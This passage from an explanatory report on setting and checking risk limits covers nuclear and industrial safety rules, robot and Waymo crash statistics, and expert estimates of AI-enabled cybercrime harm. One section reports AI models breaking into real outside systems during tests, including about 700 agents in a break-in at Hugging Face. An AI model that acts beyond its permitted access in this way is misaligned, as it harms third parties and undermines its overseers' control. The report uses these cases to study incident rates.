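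In 1981 Starr proposed bounds for reactors on the same principle. He based the upper bound, a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, on the risks people normally accept in routine living. The lower bound, the design target, was about a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards. The NRC's history gives this target both as 10⁻⁸ and as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, which is 10⁻⁷. Starr meant the wide gap between the two bounds to allow for errors in the risk estimates.

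The method's advantage is that it relies on behaviour, which has consequences for people, rather than on opinions they can state without consequence. But running a risk shows acceptance only if the person knows about it and has a reasonable alternative. A fisherman, for example, may live in a town with no other work. Starr recognised that authorities and dogma can influence what the public accepts. He still applied the method to a war, assuming that society expected some long-term benefit from it, although soldiers' deaths are poor evidence of what those soldiers would have accepted.

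### Asking people directly

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and state what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The respondents generally considered current risks too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already found an acceptable balance between risk and benefit. But they accepted more risk where they saw more benefit.

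The respondents also rated qualities of each risk, such as whether it was new, dreaded or voluntary, and these ratings helped predict how much risk they would accept for a given benefit. They could therefore think that two activities that kill the same number of people deserve different limits. Almost 40 years later, Americans still ranked the risks in nearly the same order, and dread had become more influential. Answers this stable are unlikely to be noise, though members of one civic organisation don't represent a whole country.

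*Risk Within Reason* argues that society overreacts to improbable but striking dangers, such as traces of carcinogens, and does too little about cars and diet. This is a reason not to build public fears into limits, since a regulator who follows them may spend money on a dreaded risk when the same money could have saved more lives on the roads. But dread is unpleasant in itself, and people may reasonably pay to avoid a slow death from cancer. HSE took this second view in 2001 when it valued preventing a cancer death at twice the usual amount, though it planned research to check this figure.

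### The price of a small reduction in risk

Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of a safety measure with the value of preventing the deaths it should prevent. Economists call the value of preventing one death the value of a statistical life. HSE used about £1 million in 2001, meaning that an average person would pay about £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If 100,000 people each paid £10, they would spend £1 million in total and prevent one death on average. The figure isn't the price of any particular person's life, because nobody would know whose death was prevented.

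Suppose that 1,000 workers each face a risk of death of 1 in 10,000 a year, and a new machine guard would halve it:

- Expected deaths before: 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 a year
- Expected deaths after: 1,000 × 1/20,000 = 0.05 a year
- Benefit at $10 million per life: 0.05 × $10 million = $500,000 a year

The guard is worth buying if it costs less than $500,000 a year. At $4 million per life, the benefit would be only $200,000.

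Limits on safety spending depend on measurements of risk as well as value judgments. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, proposed that nuclear plants spend up to $100 to prevent one person-rem, a unit of radiation dose summed over a population. It equated this with $1 million per life, which implies one death per 10,000 person-rem. A 1992 estimate by Britain's Health and Safety Executive implies one death per 2,000 person-rem, which would make the same $100 equivalent to $200,000 per life. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose $1,000 per person-rem for its 1983 trial policy.

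HSE also accounted for when a death would be prevented. It discounted future benefits by 6% a year but raised the value of safety by 4% a year, because people pay more for safety as they get richer. A death prevented in 50 years therefore counts about 39% as much as one prevented now, compared with about 5% without the 4% increase.

A value of a statistical life, like the delivery robot's charge per point of harm, sets no upper limit on risk, so HSE uses it alongside its risk limits.

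### Reducing risk below the limit

In Britain, an employer that meets HSE's limits must still reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable". The employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. In the example above, a guard that costs $800,000 a year would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but an employer might still have to install it. HSE sets no fixed ratio for gross disproportion and expects it to vary with the circumstances. Whether the employer can afford the guard is irrelevant.

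Most employers never do this calculation. HSE normally expects them to follow established good practice, on the assumption that somebody weighed the costs and risks when the practice was adopted. It asks for an explicit comparison mainly where no such practice exists, as with some large investments.

A cost limit in reinforcement learning does not impose this duty. With a limit of 3 points a day, the delivery robot took the cycle path, which caused 2 points of harm, and the limit gave it no incentive to reduce the harm further. Taking the back streets would have avoided both points for €25 in lost earnings, or €12.50 per point. If the robot's maker valued a point at €5 and treated up to three times that, or €15, as proportionate, the duty would require the robot to take the back streets.

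The duty probably matters more in practice than the limits, which HSE admits "rarely bite". In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death in British construction averaged about 1 in 17,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000, although some groups within the industry would have faced a higher risk. In 1992, when the legal dose limit was 50 mSv a year, nuclear power workers received about 1 mSv on average. We can't tell from these figures how much of the difference the duty caused, since companies also have commercial reasons to avoid accidents.

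American radiation rules contain a similar duty, to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". In July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed new radiation protection rules, which it said would reaffirm current safety standards. The proposal would remove this duty, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation 'as low as is reasonably achievable'*. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, said the change would make the rules clearer without lowering the standard for safety. Whether doses would rise depends on how far plants would stay below the limits without the duty. The final rule is due in February 2027, according to a timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

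### Accidents that kill many people

Limits on individual risk don't distinguish between 100 separate deaths and one accident that kills 100 people. Regulators who want to treat these differently can use an FN-curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested a related criterion for reactors in 1967, which used the amount of radioactive iodine released instead of the number of deaths.

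HSE regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames. After Parliament had discussed the risks there and the operators had made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE's 1992 document describes that risk as a 1 in 5,000 chance of more than 1,500 casualties. Casualties can include the injured, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 50 deaths, but the two benchmarks are clearly different.

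Extending the limit to accidents with other death tolls requires a slope, which sets how quickly the permitted frequency falls as deaths increase. If the frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, accidents that kill 500 or more are permitted once in 50,000 years. If it falls with the square of the number of deaths, they are permitted once in 500,000 years. Canvey Island provides no evidence for choosing between these rules.

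The NRC's advisory committee proposed a mild version of such caution in 1980. It would have raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so that 100 deaths counted as about 251. Engineers at General Atomics, a reactor company, offered two alternative limits for accidents with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. One allowed 100 deaths from cancer and the other 0.1. The limits differed by a factor of 1,000 because they were meant to express different policies, not because the accident data had changed.

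### Objections to the limits

A chemical plant's neighbours never agreed to the risk it imposes on them, and a lower limit doesn't amount to consent. HSE concedes that a risk can be tolerable even if not everyone would agree to bear it. The usual reply is that nobody could build a road or a power line if every exposed person had a veto. HSE points out that electricity kills about one person in a million each year but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines. This argument is convincing when the people at risk share in the benefit, but it is much weaker for someone who lives beside a plant that makes goods for export.

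Adding up expected deaths also hides who bears the risk. A risk of 1 in 20,000 for 1,000 workers and a risk of 1 in 500 for 25 workers both produce 0.05 expected deaths a year, so a cost-benefit analysis would treat them alike. HSE's individual limit rules out the second arrangement, but it doesn't ensure that people who bear a smaller risk get a fair share of the profits. *Risk Within Reason* warns of the opposite unfairness, in which people who don't help pay for reducing their risk are likely to demand extravagant precautions.

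Some losses are hard to put on a common scale. HSE knows of no agreed weights for the death of a child compared with the death of an elderly person, or for irreversible harm to future generations. The NRC's goals cover only deaths, although its staff pointed out in 1997 that land contamination had been a major consequence of the Chernobyl accident. After Fukushima, the NRC decided to improve its cost-benefit guidance instead of exploring a separate policy on property damage.

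The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette defends cost-benefit analysis in *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis*, arguing that the fault lies with people who use it in biased ways. A regulator also has to weigh different losses against each other even if nobody writes down the weights, and written weights are easier to challenge. These are good reasons to use cost-benefit analysis as one input to a decision, as HSE does, but they don't justify treating a loss as zero just because nobody has found a price for it.

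People may tolerate a risk without finding it acceptable. Fischhoff and colleagues' respondents lived with many risks that they considered too high. A defender of Starr could answer that the respondents didn't have to pay for the extra safety and might have chosen less of it if they had known the price. HSE separates the two ideas by using "tolerable" for a risk that society will live with to secure a benefit, as long as the risk is properly controlled. On that definition, a company that stops controlling a risk can't defend it by saying that people tolerated it before.

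## What records of deployed systems can confirm

An accident record can show that a machine stays within its harm budget if it includes both the number of accidents and the hours of use, and covers enough hours. It can also show that a prediction behind the budget was wrong. For example, if robots that obey the contact force limits keep breaking fingers, those limits don't prevent the injuries they are meant to prevent.

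### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a machine has the same probability p of causing a certain harm each time someone uses it. The chance that n independent uses all end without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after such a clean record, statisticians usually look for the p that would have given the record only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

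If a system is used n times without harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of harm is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this rule of three to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 100 uses without harm, the rate could still be as high as 3%. To confirm with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, an operator needs about three million uses without a harmful event, or about 4.7 million in total if one occurs. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* presents a formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 99%, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6.

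A machine that is twice as safe as required, causing harm once in two million uses on average, would probably fail this test, because it has only a 22% chance of getting through three million uses without causing harm.

The table applies the rule to some of the limits from other industries.

| Limit | Clean record needed |
|---|---|
| HSE's highest tolerable risk for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year | 30,000 person-years |
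| HSE's "broadly acceptable" risk, 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 3 million person-years |
| Dangerous failures of a robot's safety function, 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | 6.8 million robot-hours |
| One catastrophic failure condition in an airplane, 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion flight-hours |

Ten thousand robots that each run 2,000 hours a year would reach 6.8 million hours in about four months, but someone would have to notice every failure, including those that happen when nobody is nearby. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes flies about 75 million hours in its lifetime, so 40 such fleets would have to fly from first flight to retirement without the failure. Airplane makers therefore have to calculate the probability of such failures in advance.

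The bound also depends on how carefully people looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no harmful events in a drug trial to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. If only one in ten harmful events is recorded, the bound rises from 3/n to 30/n.

The recorded uses must also be independent of one another and similar to future uses. A thousand copies of a driving program share the same flaws. If the program misreads a certain road sign, a million trips through towns without that sign won't reveal the flaw, and any copy that later encounters the sign may fail.

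A new version of the machine may have a different p. A developer that releases a new AI model every three months, and gets a million uses of each, never reaches three million for any of them. Combining the counts across versions helps only if there is separate evidence that each version is at least as safe as the one before. A change of setting, such as moving a robot from a fenced cell to an open workbench, causes the same problem.

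### Robot accidents without a denominator

Several researchers have counted accidents with industrial robots. Layne searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" (*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, 2023). *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) used severe injury reports from the federal safety regulator. Lee, Shin and Lim collected Korean accident reports (*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, 2021). Suresh, Konda and colleagues examined claims to Ohio's state insurer, which covers about two thirds of the state's workers (*Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, 2026).

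| Source | Place and period | Count | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 34 with stationary robots; at least 24 during maintenance |
| *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* | US, 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | 54 with stationary robots, 23 with mobile ones |
| Lee and colleagues | Korea, 2009–2019 | 369 accidents | 191 people trapped or crushed, 134 collisions |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 85% led to at most seven days off work |

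These counts don't include the hours people spent within a robot's reach, so they can't be used to calculate a rate per hour of exposure. Lee and colleagues write that Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries, but a country with twice as many robots would have twice as many accidents if its robots were equally safe. Suresh and colleagues could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for some employers. Even with those numbers, they could have calculated only injuries per employee, and many employees never go near a robot.

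The American counts are probably also too low. Layne had no clear definition of a robot and relied on keywords. In Ohio, most very large employers insure themselves, so their claims are missing. This gap could be serious, because at least 29 of the 41 deaths in the national census happened at employers with more than 100 workers.

The Korean reports do help show which contact limits matter most. People were trapped or crushed in 52% of the accidents and struck in 36%, and the hands and fingers were the most common site of injury, at 31%. ISO's separate limits for clamping and for brief bumps therefore address the usual kinds of accident. But 43% of the accidents happened during maintenance, when a worker may be inside the fence with a powerful robot not designed for contact with people.

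Nobody can tell from the Ohio claims how many people were hurt by a robot that was supposed to stay within ISO's contact limits. Suresh and colleagues class 76% of the claims as collaborative, but they use the word for applications such as assembly, welding and material handling in a shared workspace, and their data begin 15 years before ISO published the limits. The claims also include injuries from overexertion (about a fifth of the total) and falls (about a tenth).

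Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that safety standards may have helped. The number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose eightfold between 1993 and 2017, so claims per robot may have fallen further. But the contact limits date from 2016, so they could have affected only the last few years of the data. The data also end in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted factory work.

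EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* (2024) reports that an increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduces injuries by 1.2 per 100 full-time workers. This figure covers all work injuries, not only those caused by robots. Robots could lower the total by taking over dangerous jobs even if they sometimes hurt the workers who remain.

### Robots that exceed the contact limits

Accident records can test the contact limits only if robots comply with them. But IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), guidance from the German accident insurers' research institute, refers to earlier studies in which many robot applications exceeded the limits because their safety parameters were wrong. IFA calls these hazards avoidable but gives no count.

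An injury caused by such a robot is evidence about the installation, not about the limit. A lack of injuries could mean that the limit is stricter than necessary, or that people stayed out of the robot's way.

Installers check compliance by letting the robot hit a measuring device that uses a spring and a pad to imitate the body. In IFA's example, the installer sets the robot to detect contact at 50 N. For the back of the hand, the device has a spring stiffness of 75 N/mm, and the measurements must not exceed a force of 250 N or a pressure of 205 N/cm². If either is higher, the installer can lower the robot's speed and measure again.

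The reading depends on the spring, so IFA converts limits between devices by keeping the absorbed energy the same. If F_D is the force at which the robot detects the contact, F the highest force and k the combined stiffness of spring and pad, its equation for the energy absorbed after detection simplifies to

E = (F² − F_D²) / 2k

With IFA's value of about 130 N/mm for the pad, the combined stiffness is about 48 N/mm for the spring in the example and 21 N/mm for a softer spring of 25 N/mm. An impact that measures 250 N on the device with the stiffer spring would measure only about 170 N on the softer one. An installer who compared the softer device's reading with the harder device's limit could approve a robot that hits too hard. IFA recommends at least two measurements, one with a hard device and one with a soft one, because its conversion ignores how the robot's controls react during the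 impact.

### Crash rates of self-driving cars

Records of driverless taxis include the exposure data that the robot studies lack. Waymo publishes its crashes and mileage, and by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table shows how many crashes its cars were involved in per million miles, with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
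|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The comparison works because human drivers have serious-injury crashes fairly often, at a rate of 0.21 per million miles. A fleet therefore needs to drive only about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it does better. Waymo's figures imply about three of these crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

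With three events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles. The fleet would clearly meet a budget of half the human rate, but the data can't show whether it meets a budget of 0.01. The count could rise, because Waymo lists a crash's severity as unknown if it can't obtain the police report in time.

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven enough miles for a meaningful test. Even if a fleet had no fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, that record would show only that its fatal crash rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles.

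Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, independently reached a similar conclusion. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The rates were 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). IIHS's own summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles.

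People can disagree about what counts as a crash. Until 2025, federal rules required companies to report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas human drivers report only about half of their crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have told the police, and kept only 22% of the 736 crashes they examined from all companies. Even if they had kept twice as many of Waymo's driverless crashes, Waymo's crash rate would still have been 37% below the human rate.

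Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82% lower.

Results also vary a lot with the city and the type of crash, which an overall percentage doesn't show. IIHS reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 84% fewer in Austin. The two sets of figures cover different years and kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each other.

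Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. The comparison also excludes freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also have reservations because the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. These points limit where the measured rates apply, but don't make them wrong.

Human drivers include people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A passenger could reasonably want a car that is safer than an alert, sober driver, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. A study of insurance claims described by Waymo made a stricter comparison by including only newer human-driven cars. Waymo's advantage in injury claims fell from 92% to 90%, so the age of other people's cars explains little of it.

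Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would weaken the statistics. The total therefore can't show that the latest release is as safe as earlier ones. Waymo says it uses separate criteria to decide what is "safe enough" before each release, and that the comparison isn't meant to define it.

Other companies don't publish their mileage. IIHS counted 50 crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox that people would probably have reported to the police, but without those figures it couldn't tell which company's cars crash more often.

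### Incidents involving general-purpose AI

For general-purpose AI, the public records are closer to the robot accident counts than to Waymo's data. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, counts multiple reports of the same event as one incident. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. If AI use doubled from 2023 to 2024, incidents per use fell by 22%. The count can also rise because journalists pay more attention. An incident can be anything from an embarrassing error to a death, so the total doesn't measure the amount of harm.

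Drug regulators face a similar problem with side effects that doctors and patients report on their own initiative. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises against calculating a side effect's frequency from such reports, even when a company has data on how many people took the drug. The guidance instead recommends the 3/n bound, where n is the number of patients studied, although this can make a side effect that nobody observed look more common than it is.

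An AI developer could do the same by checking a random sample of conversations. If reviewers find no harm in 3,000 of them, the rate of harm they can recognise is probably below 1 in 1,000. To show that the rate is below 1 in a million, they would have to review three million conversations and again find no harm.

A model that answers 100 million requests a day passes three million in about 43 minutes, so the number of uses isn't the obstacle. But most harm from an answer would happen later and elsewhere, as when someone follows bad medical advice, and the developer may never hear of it. If one harmful answer in 1,000 comes to light, the bound on the rate of harmful answers after n answers without a reported harm is 3,000/n.

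In 2026, AI models from several developers entered real outside systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it judged that its models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment. CNN reported that Meta had confirmed a case (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026), and the Indian Express reported that Google had too (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026).

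These incidents show that the rate of such behaviour isn't zero, at least under test conditions. Estimating the rate would also require a developer to publish the number of comparable tests. Four independent incidents in a million tests, for example, would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 10 per million.

But failures are probably not independent when many copies of a model work together. The evaluation group METR found that about 700 agents took part in a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). Counting this as 700 separate failures would exaggerate the evidence, but recording only one incident would hide how many agents were involved.

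Operating records are too short to confirm that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 1,000 per year would take about 3,000 years of operation without a catastrophe, and developers replace their models long before that. Anyone who wants a number for this risk has to ask experts to estimate it.

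## Expert estimates of harm from general-purpose AI

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published a method for estimating harms with little historical data. No data exist on how much damage criminals will do with the next AI model, so SaferAI divides that question into smaller ones and puts them to specialists, a structured procedure called expert elicitation.

### From a scenario to a yearly loss

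Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. In cybercrime, the types of attacker, target and attack form 560 combinations, and the researchers keep a few that are plausible and important.
2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. An attempt succeeds only if the attacker completes a whole chain of steps, so the probability of success is itself a product.
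3. Estimate a baseline, meaning the value of each factor if attackers had no useful AI, from crime statistics and incident reports.
4. Choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to represent how capable an AI is.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve the tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into a distribution of yearly harm, with and without AI.

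The fifth step uses a modified Delphi process. In the classic version, experts give estimates anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers in between. SaferAI's experts also meet to discuss their reasons. For each factor and each level of AI ability, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

In the last step, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation. The result shows how uncertain the experts are about the average yearly loss, but not how much losses would vary from year to year.

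### How errors multiply

Suppose 100 attackers each make 2 attempts a year, and AI changes three of the four factors.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 6% | 1.2 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million | 1 |
| Expected yearly harm | $10 million | $21.6 million | 2.16 |

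The harm more than doubles, even though no single factor rises by more than half. Errors also multiply. If all four factors are 20% too high, the total is about twice the true value, and if all four are twice their true values, the total is 16 times too high. Independent errors partly cancel because some are too high and others too low, so if each factor is typically off by a factor of two, the total is typically off by a factor of about four.

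The harm that AI adds is even less certain than the total. In the example, the estimated added harm is $11.6 million. If the experts overestimated the number of attackers, the attempts and the success rate with AI by 20% each, the true total is $12.5 million and AI adds only $2.5 million. The estimated total would be 73% too high, while the estimated added harm would be 4.6 times the true figure.

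Small errors in the estimated probability of each step also compound. An attack with five steps, each with a 55% chance of success, succeeds about 5% of the time. At 57% per step it succeeds 6% of the time, and at 60% almost 8%. Few experts could reliably tell 57% from 60%, but the difference would raise the total from $21.6 million to $28 million.

SaferAI also assumes that the factors are independent. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this assumption is rarely justified. Suppose experts think that the success rate with AI will be either 3% or 9%, and the number of attackers either 60 or 180. The averages are still 6% and 120, so the model gives $21.6 million. But if a high success rate attracts more attackers, the high values occur together and the expected harm is $27 million. A model with ten factors has 45 pairs that could be linked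 like this, and estimating every link would take much more of the experts' time.

### Nine models of cybercrime

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. The scenario has ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so a full set is 50 estimates per expert in each of two rounds. According to SaferAI's post about the work, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one such scenario takes eight weeks and costs $10,000.

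For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values. In the table, attackers' skill runs from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable states).

| Scenario | Attackers' skill | Who estimated AI's effect | Estimated harm with the AI of late 2025 |
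|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent messages | 1 | AI | Rises most |
| Data theft | 2 | AI | Rises |
| Sale of stolen access | 2 | AI | Rises |
| Overloading of online services | 3 | AI | Rises |
| Ransomware, small companies | 3 | Nine experts | Rises |
| Ransomware, large companies | 3 | AI | Falls |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure | 4 | AI | Rises |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure | 4 | AI | Rises |
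| Espionage | 5 | AI | Falls |

The seven rises are weaker evidence than they look because the researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers. They also assumed that attackers could use all of the AI's capabilities, as if it had no safeguards.

The two falls may be partly a product of the arithmetic. The AI estimators argued that current tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. For quantities without a natural maximum, the model calculates the mean from the ends of the range, a and b, and the most likely value, m:

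mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the baseline number of attackers is most likely 100 but could be anywhere from 60 to 500, the mean is 160. If an estimator then says that AI raises the most likely number to 110, with a range from 90 to 130, the mean is 110. The mean in the model therefore falls by almost a third, although the estimator expected a rise.

The results also depended heavily on whether experts or an AI made the estimates. For small-company ransomware, the AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When multiplied together, the experts' estimates gave a far larger increase in total harm than the AI's, in places more than ten times larger. If the AI's estimates were similarly low elsewhere, the other eight models understate the increase by the experts' standards, though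 the experts could be the ones who are wrong.

The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 100%. They were less certain about the quantities when the hypothetical AI was more capable. The mean of their combined distribution was higher than three quarters of the simulated results, so a minority of very high values largely determined the mean.

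Murray and colleagues compare the logarithms of the ratios to find out what drives an increase. In the invented example, the number of attempts per attacker accounts for about 53% of the increase (ln 1.5 / ln 2.16), and the number of attackers and the success rate account for about 24% each. No factor was consistently the largest driver across the nine models. The number of attempts per attacker never was, because the AI estimators predicted that limited infrastructure and the risk of arrest would hold attackers back. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which is sensible because the results depend so much on who does the estimating.

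### Other estimates from 2026

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates total losses from AI-enabled cybercrime, with a baseline of $500 billion a year worldwide and a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The baseline comes from a study that compared 27 earlier estimates and combined surveys of victims with spending on defence. Victims reported only $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, so the baseline depends heavily on unreported losses.

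The paper calculates how far safeguards would have to reduce attackers' access to a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which testers evaluated in April 2026. To keep the added harm at $1 billion a year, that access would have to fall to 1.5% of what it would be if anyone could use the model through a public interface. Public access would therefore add about $67 billion in harm a year. This estimate scales with the baseline, whose 90% interval alone gives a range of $13 billion to $133 billion. The other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, which they call illustrative.

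Anterola and colleagues also tried the method on biological weapons but found the evidence too thin to support a number. The most direct evidence comes from uplift trials, which compare people who have access to an AI with a control group. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that the results depend on who takes part, for how long and on which tasks, and that people who base decisions on a trial often don't know when its results no longer apply. A short trial with students, for example, would reveal little about what trained scientists could do in a year. Participants in a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also said that testing lags behind the abilities of the most advanced models.

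The absence of attacks gives only a loose upper limit on their rate. If no attack of a certain kind has happened in 20 years, the rule of three puts the rate below about 15% a year. This limit applies only to the past, before attackers had capable AI.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds. Each expert gave probabilities for five levels of severity, but only for risks in their own field. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. The table shows the average probability of a catastrophe by late 2030, both if organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks and if they take cost-effective ones.

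| Risk | No new measures | Cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI that pursues unintended goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had a probability of at least 10%. The averages imply only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is 21.5% or more. If the risks were independent, that chance would be at least 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warn against assuming this because the outcomes are probably correlated and the experts didn't estimate a joint probability. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone build a weapon fits both of the first two rows.

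Forecasting tournaments produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but one of them defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths. Nobody can tell from these numbers how much of the gap comes from the definition and how much from who was asked. Specialists in a risk probably take it more seriously than general forecasters do, and they also know more about it.

### Whether the experts are accurate

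Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. The events in all of these studies either haven't happened yet or can't be observed, so the researchers couldn't test their experts this way and used weaker checks.

In one test, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities in a baseline model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the model to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test had only one reviewer and covered the world without AI, for which data exist. An expert who can spot a wrong figure for current attacks may not be able to predict the figures for future ones.

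Another check was whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they should unless they have good reason to think the others are wrong. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 among the nine experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some of them hardly adjusted their confidence. One expert, perhaps overlooking the baseline, gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

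*Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists performance weighting among the standard techniques in high-stakes fields. This method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. SaferAI weighted its experts equally. Performance weighting would have helped only if skill on the test questions carries over to questions about future AI, which seems plausible for cybercrime but much less certain for loss of control.

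A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubts that breaking the estimate into small questions is useful, and would instead show experts the AI model, describe what it can do and ask them directly for the yearly damage. The commenter argues that experts who agree on the parts but not on the total disagree with how the organisers combined the parts, and that the method hides this disagreement. SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that they may each imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. It cites older research in favour of breaking questions down, but concedes that the gain may be lost when the answers are combined. SaferAI would like to try both approaches and compare them.

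### Attackers who adapt and scenarios nobody modelled

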